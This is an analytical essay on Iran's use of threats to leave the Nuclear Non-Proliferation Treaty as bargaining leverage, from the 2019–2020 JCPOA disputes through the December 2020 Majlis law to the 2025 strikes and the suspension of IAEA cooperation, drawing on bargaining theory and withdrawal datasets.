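A threat to leave becomes less credible with repetition. If an opponent hears the same warning for years and lowers its estimate of the chance of exit from 50 to 30 percent, its expected loss from waiting in the worked example falls to 30, and the concession is no longer worth making. The state can restore its credibility by taking a step towards leaving, but each step also makes an attack more likely.

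Helfer explains that an easy exit helps negotiators because more states will join a treaty, and accept deeper commitments, if they know they can leave. Once the treaty is in force, the same exit clause tempts members to threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members who fear that their partners may leave also have less reason to invest in complying. Most of the exit clauses he reviewed do not require a state to explain why it is leaving. Those in arms control treaties usually do, but, as with Article X, the requirement does little to discourage a threat.

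### From threat to exit and back

Kwong (2025), in *Bargaining Short of the Bomb*, applied this kind of reasoning to Iran for the Carnegie Endowment in April 2025, two months before the June strikes. Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies and air defences, and the E3 were considering snapback. She thought Iran might regard the threat to leave the NPT as one of the strongest cards it had left, because it could make the threat without deciding to build a bomb. She describes a possible escalation:

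1. Iran threatens to leave unless, for example, the United States and others restrain Israel or ease sanctions. It could also seek support from developing countries that think the treaty discriminates against them.
2. If that fails, Iran gives notice under Article X. The three-month deadline might bring other governments to the table, and Iran could offer to retract the notice in return for concessions.
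3. If it is still unsatisfied, Iran completes its withdrawal.
4. Iran then offers to come back, for a price.

Kwong expects that actually leaving the treaty might reduce Iran's leverage. Governments that had tried and failed to keep Iran in would have little faith that Iran would honour a deal to return. Because Iran would no longer be bound by its pledge not to build a weapon, they might also decide that they had to use the harshest measures available. In the example, once the state has left, its opponent has already suffered part of the loss that it might have made concessions to avoid. The state can offer to undo some of the damage, but the opponent will give that offer little weight.

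The second step seems more dangerous for Iran than her sequence suggests. The deadline might persuade some governments to negotiate, but it could also lead others to attack, a danger North Korea escaped in 1993.

Kwong expects even a strategy of threatening withdrawal to provoke diplomatic, economic and legal retaliation, and perhaps a military response. She also points out that if Iran's neighbours reacted by developing nuclear capabilities, Iran would lose some of the security that its own programme was supposed to provide.

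She advises other governments to combine pressure with assurances. European states could offer economic relief if Iran restated its commitment to the NPT, complied fully with its safeguards agreement and limited enrichment. If Iran invoked Article X instead, the E3 could trigger snapback. They triggered it anyway in August 2025, so they can no longer threaten to do so. She does not want to take away Iran's right to withdraw.

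One objection is that rewarding Iran for staying in the treaty would encourage it and other states to threaten to leave in the future. Kwong partly answers this by attaching conditions that would require Iran to give up more than the threat itself. But a government that gets relief after threatening to leave may still conclude that the threat worked.

Kwong notes that if the E3 had let the snapback deadline pass, Iran might have concluded that its threats had worked, even if the Europeans had held back for other reasons. Outside observers can make the same mistake. A concession that follows a threat is evidence of leverage only if the other side probably would not have made it otherwise.

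### Why more nuclear capability can mean less leverage

An exit threat frightens people mainly because of what the state might do afterwards. If a country with no nuclear industry threatened to leave the NPT, other governments would probably regret it and carry on as before. The threat's force therefore depends on nuclear latency, the ability of a state without a nuclear weapon to build one fairly quickly.

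In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) finds that a state has the most leverage at a "sweet spot" between too little nuclear latency and too much. He studies the threat to build a bomb as a bargaining chip, not the threat to leave a treaty.

The reason is a trade-off between threats and assurances. According to a summary of his work by the Center for Global Security Research, a policy centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, the more a state threatens to proliferate, the harder it becomes to promise restraint in return for a concession. A state with very little nuclear capability can easily promise restraint, but nobody fears its threat. A state that could finish a bomb in weeks can make a frightening threat, but its opponent may suspect that it would take the concession and build the bomb anyway.

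The expected-cost formulas from the worked example show how this could happen. L, the cost of the state getting a bomb, is again 100, and a concession costs 40. A strike costs 55 in total, as in the last column of the earlier table. The probabilities are invented.

| Latency | Chance of a bomb if the opponent waits | Chance of a bomb after a concession | Cost of waiting | Cost of conceding | Cheapest choice |
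|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 percent | 0 percent | 10 | 40 | Wait |
| Middle | 60 percent | 5 percent | 60 | 45 | Concede |
| High | 90 percent | 60 percent | 90 | 100 | Strike |

As a state's nuclear latency, or its capacity to build a weapon, rises from the middle to the high level, its threat becomes more believable, but its promise of restraint loses credibility faster. The state ends up facing an attack, whereas a less advanced programme would have won it a deal.

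Volpe developed the argument in a 2023 book. According to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*, he finds that the boundaries of the sweet spot match the capacity to make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. He tests this on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, which all used latency to bargain with superpowers. Japan and West Germany were American allies, so the mechanism is supposed to work between allies as well as adversaries.

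Tying the sweet spot to fissile material helps because outsiders can often observe that material before the bargaining ends. Otherwise, an analyst could too easily explain a failed threat afterwards by deciding that the state had too much latency or too little. Four case studies can show how the trade-off works, but not how often it decides the outcome. Iran's enrichment level is also only one influence on whether others believe its promises. Inspections matter too, and a state with advanced centrifuges under full IAEA monitoring might offer better assurances than a less capable state that admits no inspectors.

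Kwong thinks Iran went past the useful level. In her view, its expanded enrichment and its limits on IAEA monitoring made the threat to build a weapon "too credible", so other governments stopped believing that the programme was peaceful. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly concludes that Iran tried to use its near-weapons capability for strategic ends in the regional war of 2023 to 2025, but that the programme ultimately undermined its security. This supports the idea that more latency can hurt, but it is weaker evidence for the exact trade-off Volpe describes, because Iran's air defences and allies were collapsing in the same period.

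Threatening to leave the treaty may impress an opponent, but leaving would probably make Iran's later promises harder to believe. It would end Iran's pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons and the treaty's inspections, which are the best means of making those promises credible.

### What the record of other exit threats shows

Political scientists have more data on withdrawals from international organisations than on withdrawals from security treaties. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) has the largest collection, with 488 exits since 1914 across 198 countries and 534 organisations, including suspensions of members by organisations. Of these, 387 were withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year.

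They argue that withdrawal is usually a bargaining tool, which states use when ordinary diplomacy inside the organisation has failed. States are more likely to leave if their preferences have diverged from those of other members or if their relative power is declining. A declining state expects to bargain from a weaker position later, so it has a reason to take risks now. This fits Kwong's description of Iran in 2025 quite well.

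By some calculations cited in the brief, about 90 percent of withdrawal threats do not end in withdrawal. This figure does not show how often threats succeed, since a state may stay because it got what it wanted or because it was bluffing. The brief gives no overall rate at which threats obtained concessions, and says only that the conditions under which they lead to change are "quite nuanced".

The paper's best example of a successful threat involves the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. The first Trump administration announced in 2018 that it would leave, negotiated lower costs for the United States, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The paper also credits Trump's threats to leave NATO with speeding up European defence spending. That case is less clear, because the allies had already agreed on the spending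 target in 2014 and were also worried about Russia.

Other counts suggest that the 90 percent figure depends on how a threat is defined. In a conference paper on 73 regional organisations, Tverskoi found more than 120 withdrawal threats and more than 50 exits between 1945 and 2022. Some of those exits may have come without a prior threat, so the two numbers do not give a rate, but they make exit look more likely than one in ten. Threats also do not always get the state making them what it wants. According to *Between Crisis and Revival*, an article on regional organisations, institutional change after exit threats and exits often strengthens the organisation.

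Leaving also hurts the departing state. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) reports that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade such states, that other countries sign fewer treaties with them, and that they are less likely to win temporary seats on the Security Council. Schmidt, in another conference paper, estimates that the other members of a treaty ratify 7.9 percent fewer agreements with a departing state over the next seven years. These penalties would deter Iran less than a well-connected country, because Iran already has poor credit, few new treaty partners and heavy sanctions. In this respect, Iran's threat should be more believable than most.

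It is unclear how far these findings apply to the NPT. Good Authority's *Good to know: exiting an international organization* explains that the dataset leaves out treaties with no permanent headquarters, such as New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty. The NPT has no secretariat of its own, so the dataset would not count a withdrawal from it, although it presumably would count North Korea's 1994 departure from the IAEA.

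When a state threatens to leave an ordinary organisation, the other members mostly fear losing its money and participation. That gives rich countries such as the United States an advantage, and many of the successful threats have been American. A state that threatens to leave the NPT is instead threatening to stop restraining itself, which can give a fairly weak country some power over much stronger ones. But the stronger countries can respond with force, a risk the United States did not face when it threatened to withdraw over postal rates.

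Leaving an organisation is also easier to repair than leaving the NPT. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that withdraw from organisations eventually return. If a state built a bomb after leaving the NPT, its return would be worth little unless it also gave up the weapon. The NPT leaves less time to find a compromise, because Article X sets a notice period of three months, while most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year.

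Their finding that withdrawals rarely spread from one country to another may matter for the NPT too, because the regional chain of exits that Kwong warns about is a large part of why an Iranian withdrawal would be so damaging. No state followed North Korea out in 2003. But Saudi Arabia has said it would match an Iranian bomb, and North Korea's neighbours had American protection, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring.

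Finally, the states that an exit would harm cannot always prevent it. The Postal Union's members could grant what the United States wanted because it was asking them to change their own rules. But Iran's main grievances are sanctions and military attacks. An Iranian exit would harm nearly all the NPT's members to some degree, but only a few of them, chiefly the United States and the E3, could offer Iran relief. Israel, whose restraint Iran might demand, has never joined the treaty.

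## Iran's threats up to the 2020 sanctions dispute

The UN Security Council first took up Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, despite Iran's earlier threats. According to USIP, the government first warned in September 2005 that it might stop applying the Additional Protocol, and a Majlis bill that November turned the warning into a legal requirement. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council anyway, and in December 2006 the Council imposed sanctions because Iran had not stopped enriching uranium.

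Iran carried out its threat to stop applying the Additional Protocol, but it stayed in the NPT through every UN Security Council sanctions resolution up to 2010. That made its later warnings that it would leave the treaty if referred to the Council less credible.

### From the American exit to the letter of May 2019

Talk of leaving the treaty returned in 2018. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council raised the possibility before the United States left the JCPOA, according to *Will U.S. Sanctions Snapback Force Iran Out of the NPT?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States left on 8 May, and Iran remained in the NPT.

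Iran's formal response was milder and did not mention leaving the NPT. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, wrote to the UN secretary-general on 10 May, and Iran's ambassador, Khoshroo (2018), circulated the text in *Letter dated 11 May 2018 from the Permanent Representative*. Zarif listed American failures going back to 2016 and asked the remaining participants to ensure that Iran was compensated. If they did not, he wrote, Iran would have the right to take "appropriate action".

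In 2020, Zarif cited three other letters from 2018, which he had sent to Federica Mogherini, the EU foreign policy chief who coordinated the JCPOA. IRNA's *Zarif* (2020), a report from Iran's state news agency, dates them to 10 May, 26 August and November. He said Iran announced in the November letter that it had started and completed the JCPOA's dispute procedure and would begin reducing its commitments. He used the letters to argue that Iran had complained first, so its breaches were a lawful remedy and the Europeans had no case.

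The threat to leave the NPT came in a different letter, from President Hassan Rouhani to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. That IRNA report dates the letter to May 2018, as do Afrasiabi and Entessar (2020) in *Iran's impending exit from the NPT*. But IRNA's *Spox comments on FM Zarif's statements on NPT exit* (2020), published two days later, gives May 2019, and Zarif dated it 8 May 2019 in a letter that Iran's Foreign Ministry (2020) published. The later date is almost certainly right. Iran therefore sent its formal warning a year after the United States left the nuclear deal, when it could no longer change Washington's decision but could still hope to influence the Europeans.

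In April 2019, after the United States tightened its oil sanctions, Zarif told state media that leaving the NPT was one of Iran's many choices, but attached no demand to this. Iran's Supreme National Security Council was much more precise on 8 May. In *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019), it said Iran would stop observing the JCPOA's limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, and would drop more limits unless the other participants restored its banking and oil trade within sixty days. It also promised a "strong and immediate response" to a referral to the UN Security Council, and left the details to Rouhani's letter.

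The same day, Sputnik's *Iran May Leave NPT if UNSC Raises Concern Over Nuclear Deal* (2019) relayed an Iranian report, based on sources close to Rouhani, that Iran might leave the NPT if the UN Security Council took up the nuclear deal. Also that day, Abbas Araghchi, then deputy foreign minister, threatened that Iran would leave the JCPOA entirely if anyone attempted snapback, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019).

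Iran pressed for economic relief by breaking JCPOA limits one at a time, in steps it could reverse. It reserved the threat to leave the NPT for keeping its case away from the Security Council. In Schelling's terms, the exit threat was a deterrent, which is usually easier to make work than a threat meant to compel action.

In June 2019 Mojtaba Zolnour, who headed the Majlis's nuclear committee, tied the NPT to the sixty-day deadline, saying that Iran would "suspend implementation" of the treaty once the sixty days ran out. The treaty has no provision for suspension. By the time the deadline passed in early July, Iran had exceeded the JCPOA's limit on enriched uranium, but it did nothing about the NPT. This gave European officials reason to think that Iran might not carry out a threat against the treaty, even one with a deadline.

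### The European complaint of January 2020

On 5 January 2020, two days after an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran announced that it would no longer observe any of the JCPOA's limits on enrichment. It continued to admit IAEA inspectors and to apply the Additional Protocol.

The E3 started the JCPOA's dispute procedure on 14 January by writing to Mogherini's successor, Josep Borrell. They complained that Iran's breaches had "increasingly severe and non-reversible proliferation implications", as USIP reported. According to S&P Global (2020), they also said they were not joining the Trump administration's "maximum pressure" sanctions campaign and hoped to bring Iran back into compliance. Rouhani rejected the complaint the next day but said that Iran could reverse its nuclear steps if sanctions ended.

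The procedure has several stages, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Head Notes No New Breaches by Iran* sets out:

1. The Joint Commission, made up of the remaining participants, has fifteen days to settle the matter. It can extend this by consensus.
2. Foreign ministers then have another fifteen days, which participants can also extend by consensus.
3. Alongside the ministers or instead of them, an advisory board of three can give a nonbinding opinion within fifteen days, and the commission has five more days to consider it.
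4. If the complaining state still thinks there is significant non-performance, it may notify the Security Council, which starts the thirty days of snapback.

Without extensions, UN sanctions could have returned around mid-March 2020. A withdrawal notice under Article X sent on the day of the E3's complaint would not have taken effect until mid-April. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the actual timetable was less certain, because Iran did not formally recognise the dispute procedure and officials could not say when the first fifteen days had begun.

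Ali Larijani, the speaker of the Majlis, responded on 19 January that Iran would make a "serious decision" about its cooperation with the IAEA if Europe used "Article 37" of the deal unfairly, S&P Global reported, citing state television. Paragraph 37 covers the Security Council stage, so Larijani was threatening to respond to the E3's next move, not to the complaint they had already made.

On 20 January, Zarif went further and said that Iran would leave the NPT if the Europeans continued their "improper behavior" or sent the case to the Council. The first condition was so vague that Iran could have claimed at almost any time that the Europeans had met it. Zarif was speaking at a Majlis hearing where members were questioning his record, and CSIS saw his statement as partly political theatre.

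Over the next two days, Iranian officials softened the threat. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Abbas Mousavi, said that Zarif had only repeated Rouhani's letter, in which withdrawal was an option if the Council took up the case and the old sanctions resolutions returned. Tasnim's *JCPOA Parties Already Warned of Iran’s Plan for Possible NPT Exit* reports the remarks this way, but in IRNA's account of them, Iran says that it *will* leave. Zarif said that Iran had other steps to consider before withdrawal. The E3 could reasonably conclude that a referral would bring a serious response, though not necessarily a withdrawal notice.

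Rouhani also weakened the threat. According to Crisis Group, an organisation that studies conflicts, he said that Iran would not seek nuclear weapons "even if the JCPOA and the Safeguards are gone", and cited a religious ruling by the Supreme Leader. This reassurance was sensible for a government trying to avoid a war, but it gave anyone who believed it less reason to make concessions to keep Iran in the treaty.

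### What became of the withdrawal motion

On 28 January a group of members asked the Majlis to debate a motion that would oblige the government to leave the NPT. Mahmoud Sadeqi, who presented it, called the European move "very illogical and unacceptable", saying Iran had only retaliated for other countries' violations, according to the Young Journalists Club's *Motion for Iran to withdraw from NPT submitted to Parliament* (2020). Reuters (2020) described the motion as an apparent attempt to press the Europeans to save the JCPOA. The Majlis's presiding board received the motion along with another to punish countries that helped enforce American sanctions, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs to Discuss Motion on Quitting NPT*.

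TASS's *Bill on Iran's withdrawal from nonproliferation treaty sent to parliament's commission* reported that the motion went to the national security and foreign policy committee on 1 February with nineteen signatures. A bill needs at least fifteen. A committee member later gave the number as 47, so either the sponsors collected more signatures or one of the counts is wrong. Neither figure is close to a majority. A parliamentary election was due on 21 February, and a motion against the Europeans carried little political risk for its sponsors.

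The bill was on hold within a week. Mohammad Ebrahim Rezaie, a member of the nuclear committee, told the news agency Trend on 4 February that his colleagues had suspended it because the Europeans had stopped using the "trigger mechanism". In Trend's *MP* (2020) he added that its final approval depended on the Western side. In fact, the Europeans had kept their complaint open and given themselves more time, which was enough for the Majlis to shelve the bill without admitting that it had been a bluff.

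Some people in Iran wanted a stronger instrument. Afrasiabi and Entessar described a proposal for a *conditional* notice of withdrawal, which Iran would send before the Europeans could restore UN sanctions and would not act on if the other participants kept their commitments. They thought this would separate an Iranian exit from a drive for nuclear weapons, unlike North Korea's. (Readers should know that the US Justice Department charged Afrasiabi in 2021 with acting as an unregistered agent of Iran. He denied it, and President Biden pardoned him in 2023.)

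The proposal resembles what North Korea did in 1993, when it gave notice and named conditions for staying. Article X does not provide for conditional notice, so other governments would have had to guess whether the three-month notice period had begun. If it had, Iran would have entered the most dangerous part of withdrawal just after the United States had killed its best-known general. Otherwise, the notice would have been another letter like Rouhani's. The idea seems unlikely to have improved Iran's position much.

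### Why the E3 did not refer the case

On 24 January, Borrell (2020) announced that the participants had agreed to extend the timetable (*Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*). He visited Tehran on 4 February and said the Europeans did not intend to go to the Security Council. Emmott (2020) reported for Reuters that the extension was indefinite (*Europe to Avoid Taking Iran Nuclear Dispute to U.N*).

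Rezaie explained the extension by saying that Iran had made the Europeans back down. The Majlis motion can't have caused this, because Borrell announced the extension four days before members submitted the motion. Zarif's speech or Rouhani's letter could have contributed. Zarif spoke four days before the extension, and the Europeans had received the letter eight months earlier.

The better explanation is that the E3 never meant to refer the case, at least in early 2020. Before Larijani or Zarif had said anything that month, the E3 had described the complaint as a way to get Iran back into the deal. A referral would probably have driven Iran further away, because the UN sanctions would have returned and Araghchi had already said that Iran would then leave the JCPOA. The E3 therefore had reason to avoid a referral even if there was no chance that Iran would leave the NPT.

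They also controlled the timing. Extending the first stage required consensus, so any one of the three could have refused and moved the case towards the Council. Instead they left it unresolved. *This page explains the Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM) for the JCPOA*, a record kept by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists a meeting on 26 February at which the matter was passed to experts and another on 1 September at which the experts were told to continue. Iran lodged its own complaint against the E3 in July, and Borrell extended that timetable too. In October 2023 he still described the European complaint as unresolved.

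Some evidence supports the other reading. Borrell told reporters that progress depended on the IAEA remaining in Iran, and he stressed that Iranian officials had confirmed their commitment to safeguards. He evidently valued the inspections that Larijani and Zarif had threatened to end. The E3 had also gone about as far as they could without meeting the condition in Rouhani's letter. CSIS thought that Iran's threats were mainly intended to deter snapback and that other governments should not treat them as empty.

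Nobody outside the E3 governments knows how much weight they privately gave to the NPT. Based on the public evidence, I think the threat mattered a little, because it gave them one more reason for something they already wanted to do. They did start snapback in 2025, when Iran was making the same threat but much less of the JCPOA was left to save.

### The American attempt at snapback

The second dispute of 2020 was between the United States and most of the UN Security Council. A UN embargo on arms sales to Iran was due to expire that October, and in August the United States asked the Council to extend it. Eleven of the fifteen members abstained, including Britain, France and Germany, according to the Arms Control Association. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Council that Iran was violating the JCPOA and that the United States was starting snapback.

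The dispute was over whether the United States could still trigger the return of UN sanctions after leaving the JCPOA. Resolution 2231 gives a "JCPOA participant State" the right to complain to the Security Council. The United States pointed out that the resolution lists it among the participants and that the Council had never amended the list. The E3 replied the same day that the United States had "ceased to be a participant" when it left the deal, according to their statement on the British government's website. They added that they could not support a step incompatible with their efforts to preserve the JCPOA, according to World Nuclear News' *E3 respond to 'snapback' request on Iran agreement*.

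The American argument had some basis in the wording of one paragraph, but it would have let a state abandon a deal, penalise others for keeping it, and still use its enforcement clause. Zarif had argued against this in his letter of May 2020, saying that a state that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Borrell (2020), in *Iran/US*, relied on the simpler fact that the United States had ended its participation by presidential memorandum and had taken no part in JCPOA activities since.

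The United States announced on 19 September that the UN sanctions were back in force. The E3's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) called the American notification "incapable of having legal effect", and most Council members acted as if the sanctions had not returned.

Iran had also warned against this. In the May letter, Zarif recalled what Rouhani had told the other participants and said Iran's response to any new Council sanctions would be "firm". The E3 did not mention that warning when they rejected the American move. They cited the law and the survival of the JCPOA, which would both have applied even if Iran had never threatened to leave the NPT.

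The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Cautious Response to Washington’s Snapback Threat* says Iran's leadership chose to disregard the American step and benefit from the diplomatic clash. The Majlis, which conservatives had dominated since the February election, responded more forcefully. Its foreign policy committee wanted the atomic energy organisation to return immediately to its pre-2015 level of activity, Yeni Şafak reported. Dozens of lawmakers also proposed a double-urgency motion for automatic withdrawal from the JCPOA, not the NPT, if UN sanctions returned, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Lawmakers Propose Bill To Leave JCPOA If UN Reimposes Sanctions* (2020).

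Even that drew criticism in Iran. According to zenith, the lawyer Reza Nasri argued that the draft treated snapback as a right of the Council's permanent members, when only participants in the deal could use it. He said the Majlis would be giving the White House a document that supported its claim to that right.

The same objection applied to leaving the NPT. Rouhani had said Iran could leave if the case went to the Council and the old resolutions returned. The United States said both things had happened, while Iran and the E3 said neither had legally happened. If Iran had given notice of withdrawal, it would have conceded the American point just as Washington's closest allies were defending Iran's position.

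### The law of December 2020

The Majlis had also been preparing legislation as a form of pressure. In June its national security committee approved a motion to stop applying the Additional Protocol, according to Radio Farda's *Iran Parliamentary Committee Ratifies Bill To Leave NPT Additional Protocol* (2020). A broader bill on "strategic action" to lift sanctions reached the floor in early November, on the anniversary of the 1979 seizure of the US embassy, and lawmakers gave it single-urgency status.

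On 27 November assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist and deputy defence minister. Two days later, 232 of the 246 members present in the Majlis voted to give the bill double urgency. Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* quoted its sponsor, Mojtaba Zonnoor (also spelled Zolnour), as saying that the bill combined proposals for leaving the NPT with changes to Iran's approach to the JCPOA. He had predicted in June 2019 that Iran would suspend the treaty.

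The bill did not call for withdrawal from the NPT. Anoushirvan Mohseni Bandpey, another member, said the committee had discussed the idea but left it out, according to Trend's *Iran's parliament discuses idea of withdrawal from Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He also denied that the bill was a response to the assassination. The November vote supports his account of the bill's origins, though the killing clearly sped the bill up. On 1 December, 251 members voted for the outline.

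World Nuclear News' *Iranian parliament orders increase in uranium enrichment* lists the main requirements:

| Subject | What the bill required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent | At least 120 kilograms a year, produced at Fordow and stored in Iran | Start within two months |
| Total output | At least 500 kilograms of enriched uranium a month | None reported |
| Natanz | At least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges | Start within three months |
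| Fordow | 164 of the more advanced IR-6 centrifuges, rising to 1,000 | 20 March 2021 |
| Arak reactor | Restore the core vessel that the JCPOA had put out of use | Four months |
| Additional Protocol | Stop applying it if Europe's banking ties and oil purchases did not return to normal | One or two months, depending on the report |

Iran was then enriching uranium to about 4.5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent is still well short of weapons grade, but reaching that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade material. The bill also made it a crime to obstruct the law and required the government to propose "reciprocal action" if the other participants returned to their commitments.

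Rouhani's government opposed it. Its spokesman, Ali Rabiee, said that the bill would do nothing to lift sanctions, and that enriching to 20 percent and leaving the protocol would make them permanent. He also argued that nuclear policy belonged to the Supreme National Security Council and that no branch of government could decide it alone. (The report, Tasnim's *Cabinet Disagrees with Bill on Iran’s Withdrawal from Additional Protocol*, opens by saying that the bill would halt "voluntary implementation of the NPT", a slip worth watching for, since only the protocol was voluntary.)

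Members replied that they had consulted the council. Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program* reported that one of them, Mohammad Nabavian, suggested Iran's leaders could use the bill to obtain early concessions on sanctions. Rouhani wanted a quick return to the JCPOA with the incoming American president, Joe Biden, and showed no interest in taking that risk. The article described the bill as far from final approval, but the Guardian Council cleared it within days.

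Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, negotiated a temporary arrangement under which Iran kept some monitoring data and would hand it over if sanctions ended.

### Why the Majlis chose reduced cooperation

Bandpey said only that members wanted to avoid an emotional confrontation, so their reasons for leaving out withdrawal from the treaty have to be inferred mostly from the circumstances. The simplest reason is that the Additional Protocol was easy to drop. Iran had never ratified it, so it could stop applying it without giving notice or opening a waiting period in which others might attack. Iran had also done this in 2006.

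An NPT member could also do everything else in the bill, as long as it declared the material to the IAEA. Leaving the treaty would have added little to what Iran's engineers could do in the next few months, and Iran would have lost the support of the E3, Russia and China, which had just helped defeat the American snapback. Biden's election had also made a return to the JCPOA likely, and Washington would probably not have rejoined a nuclear deal with a state that was leaving the NPT.

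The Majlis could also more easily enforce a law on centrifuges than one on withdrawal. It could order the atomic energy organisation to install centrifuges by a given date and threaten officials who refused. A withdrawal law would have depended on the government sending a letter that Rouhani did not want to send and that the Supreme Leader had shown no sign of wanting either. Rahman Ghahremanpour, a Tehran-based analyst, later told DW that leaving the treaty had come up many times but had never become government policy.

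It is harder to judge whether the law worked as leverage. Talks on an American return to the JCPOA began in Vienna in April 2021, but Biden had favoured a return before the Majlis voted, so the law was at most a minor cause of them. The new centrifuges and the 20 percent uranium gave Iran more to trade, but they also gave the other side more to ask for, and the talks ended in August 2022 without an agreement. Rabiee's warning that the sanctions would become permanent looks more accurate in hindsight than Nabavian's hope of early concessions, although the law was only one of several reasons the talks failed.

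Once Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, it also could no longer threaten to stop, or offer to continue in return for restraint by others. In the next confrontation, it would have to threaten to restrict ordinary inspections or leave the treaty itself.

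## The 2025 strikes and the return of UN sanctions

From 2021 Iran used up most of the milder ways of putting pressure on other governments through its nuclear programme. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under a law the Majlis had passed in December 2020. In June 2022 it removed the equipment the IAEA had installed to monitor the JCPOA. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and how much uranium ore concentrate it held, and cannot reconstruct those records. Iran was also enriching uranium to 60 percent by then.

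In late 2024 and early 2025 Iranian diplomats revived Rouhani's 2019 warning and told European governments that Iran might leave the NPT if they used snapback. As in 2020, they wanted the E3 not to refer the dispute to the Security Council. But the E3 now had much more to lose by agreeing. In 2020 they could extend their complaint for as long as they liked and still refer it later, but in 2025 they would lose snapback for good on 18 October. Russia or China could then veto any new sanctions, so Iran only had to delay the E3 until that date.

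### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations" amounted to noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board was acting on a report by Director General Rafael Grossi on Iran's undeclared nuclear material and activities. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

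Iran formally replied that day by telling the IAEA that it would open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow, its deeply buried enrichment site. The reply did not involve the treaty. The agency arranged to visit the new plant on 13 June but cancelled when Israel attacked Iran that day. Eight months later, inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was.

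The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA assessed, mostly from satellite images, that the attacks had affected an unfinished reactor and seven facilities known to contain nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

On 16 June, the fourth day of bombing, Iran's foreign ministry announced that members of the Majlis were preparing a bill on leaving the NPT. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the government would have to enforce such a law but that the proposal was only being drafted, according to Arab News' *Iran says parliament is preparing bill to leave nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025). State media added that the Majlis had made no decision. The same day, President Pezeshkian repeated that the Supreme Leader's religious edict forbade nuclear weapons, much as Rouhani had done during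 the 2020 dispute.

Iran has never had a better legal case for using Article X than after two states, one of them a depositary of the treaty, bombed sites that the IAEA inspected. Baghaei was already blaming the IAEA, saying that the governments that voted for the Board's resolution had "prepared the ground for the attack".

On 25 June, the day after the ceasefire, the Majlis passed a different bill, which made the government suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted for it, JURIST reported in *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. The Guardian Council approved the bill the next day, and Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The text read out on state television, which Newsday printed, required the government to "immediately suspend all cooperation" under the NPT and the safeguards agreement until certain conditions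 were met, including "the guaranteed security of nuclear facilities and scientists". JURIST lists Iran's right to enrich uranium at home as another condition. The Supreme National Security Council would decide when the conditions had been met.

On 3 July Abbas Araghchi, by then foreign minister, wrote that Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement, and that cooperation with the IAEA would go through the Supreme National Security Council. *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that he was answering a German appeal to reverse the suspension. The IAEA holds that nobody can suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances, so in its view Iran was breaking the agreement.

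The suspension had several advantages over leaving. It took effect at once, with no three-month notice period during which Israel might attack again. The Supreme National Security Council could relax it site by site without another vote, so Iran could trade access for concessions. It also answered a complaint that many lawmakers shared, that inspectors were collecting information for Iran's enemies. A Tehran-based analyst, writing anonymously in the Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*, called the decision both a defence and an offensive strategy. (The same article says that Iran expelled the inspectors. In the IAEA's account, the agency decided to withdraw them for their own safety before the law took effect.)

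The law went from the Majlis floor to the president's signature in one week, which suggests that Iran's institutions can move fast when the leadership wants them to.

### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, out of a total enriched stock of 9,874.9 kilograms. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60 percent material.

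The IAEA uses a unit called a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If Iran's whole stock was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Iran would still have had to enrich it to weapons grade, but it had already done most of that work.

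After the attacks inspectors could no longer check most of what they had checked before:

- Iran stopped sending the accounting reports that list its nuclear material.
- Until late August, the IAEA had no access to any declared facility except the Bushehr power plant, and it inspected Bushehr only on 27 and 28 August.
- The agency is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month. It told Iran on 30 July that this check was overdue.
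- It could no longer say where the enriched uranium was, or measure the stock with its earlier accuracy.

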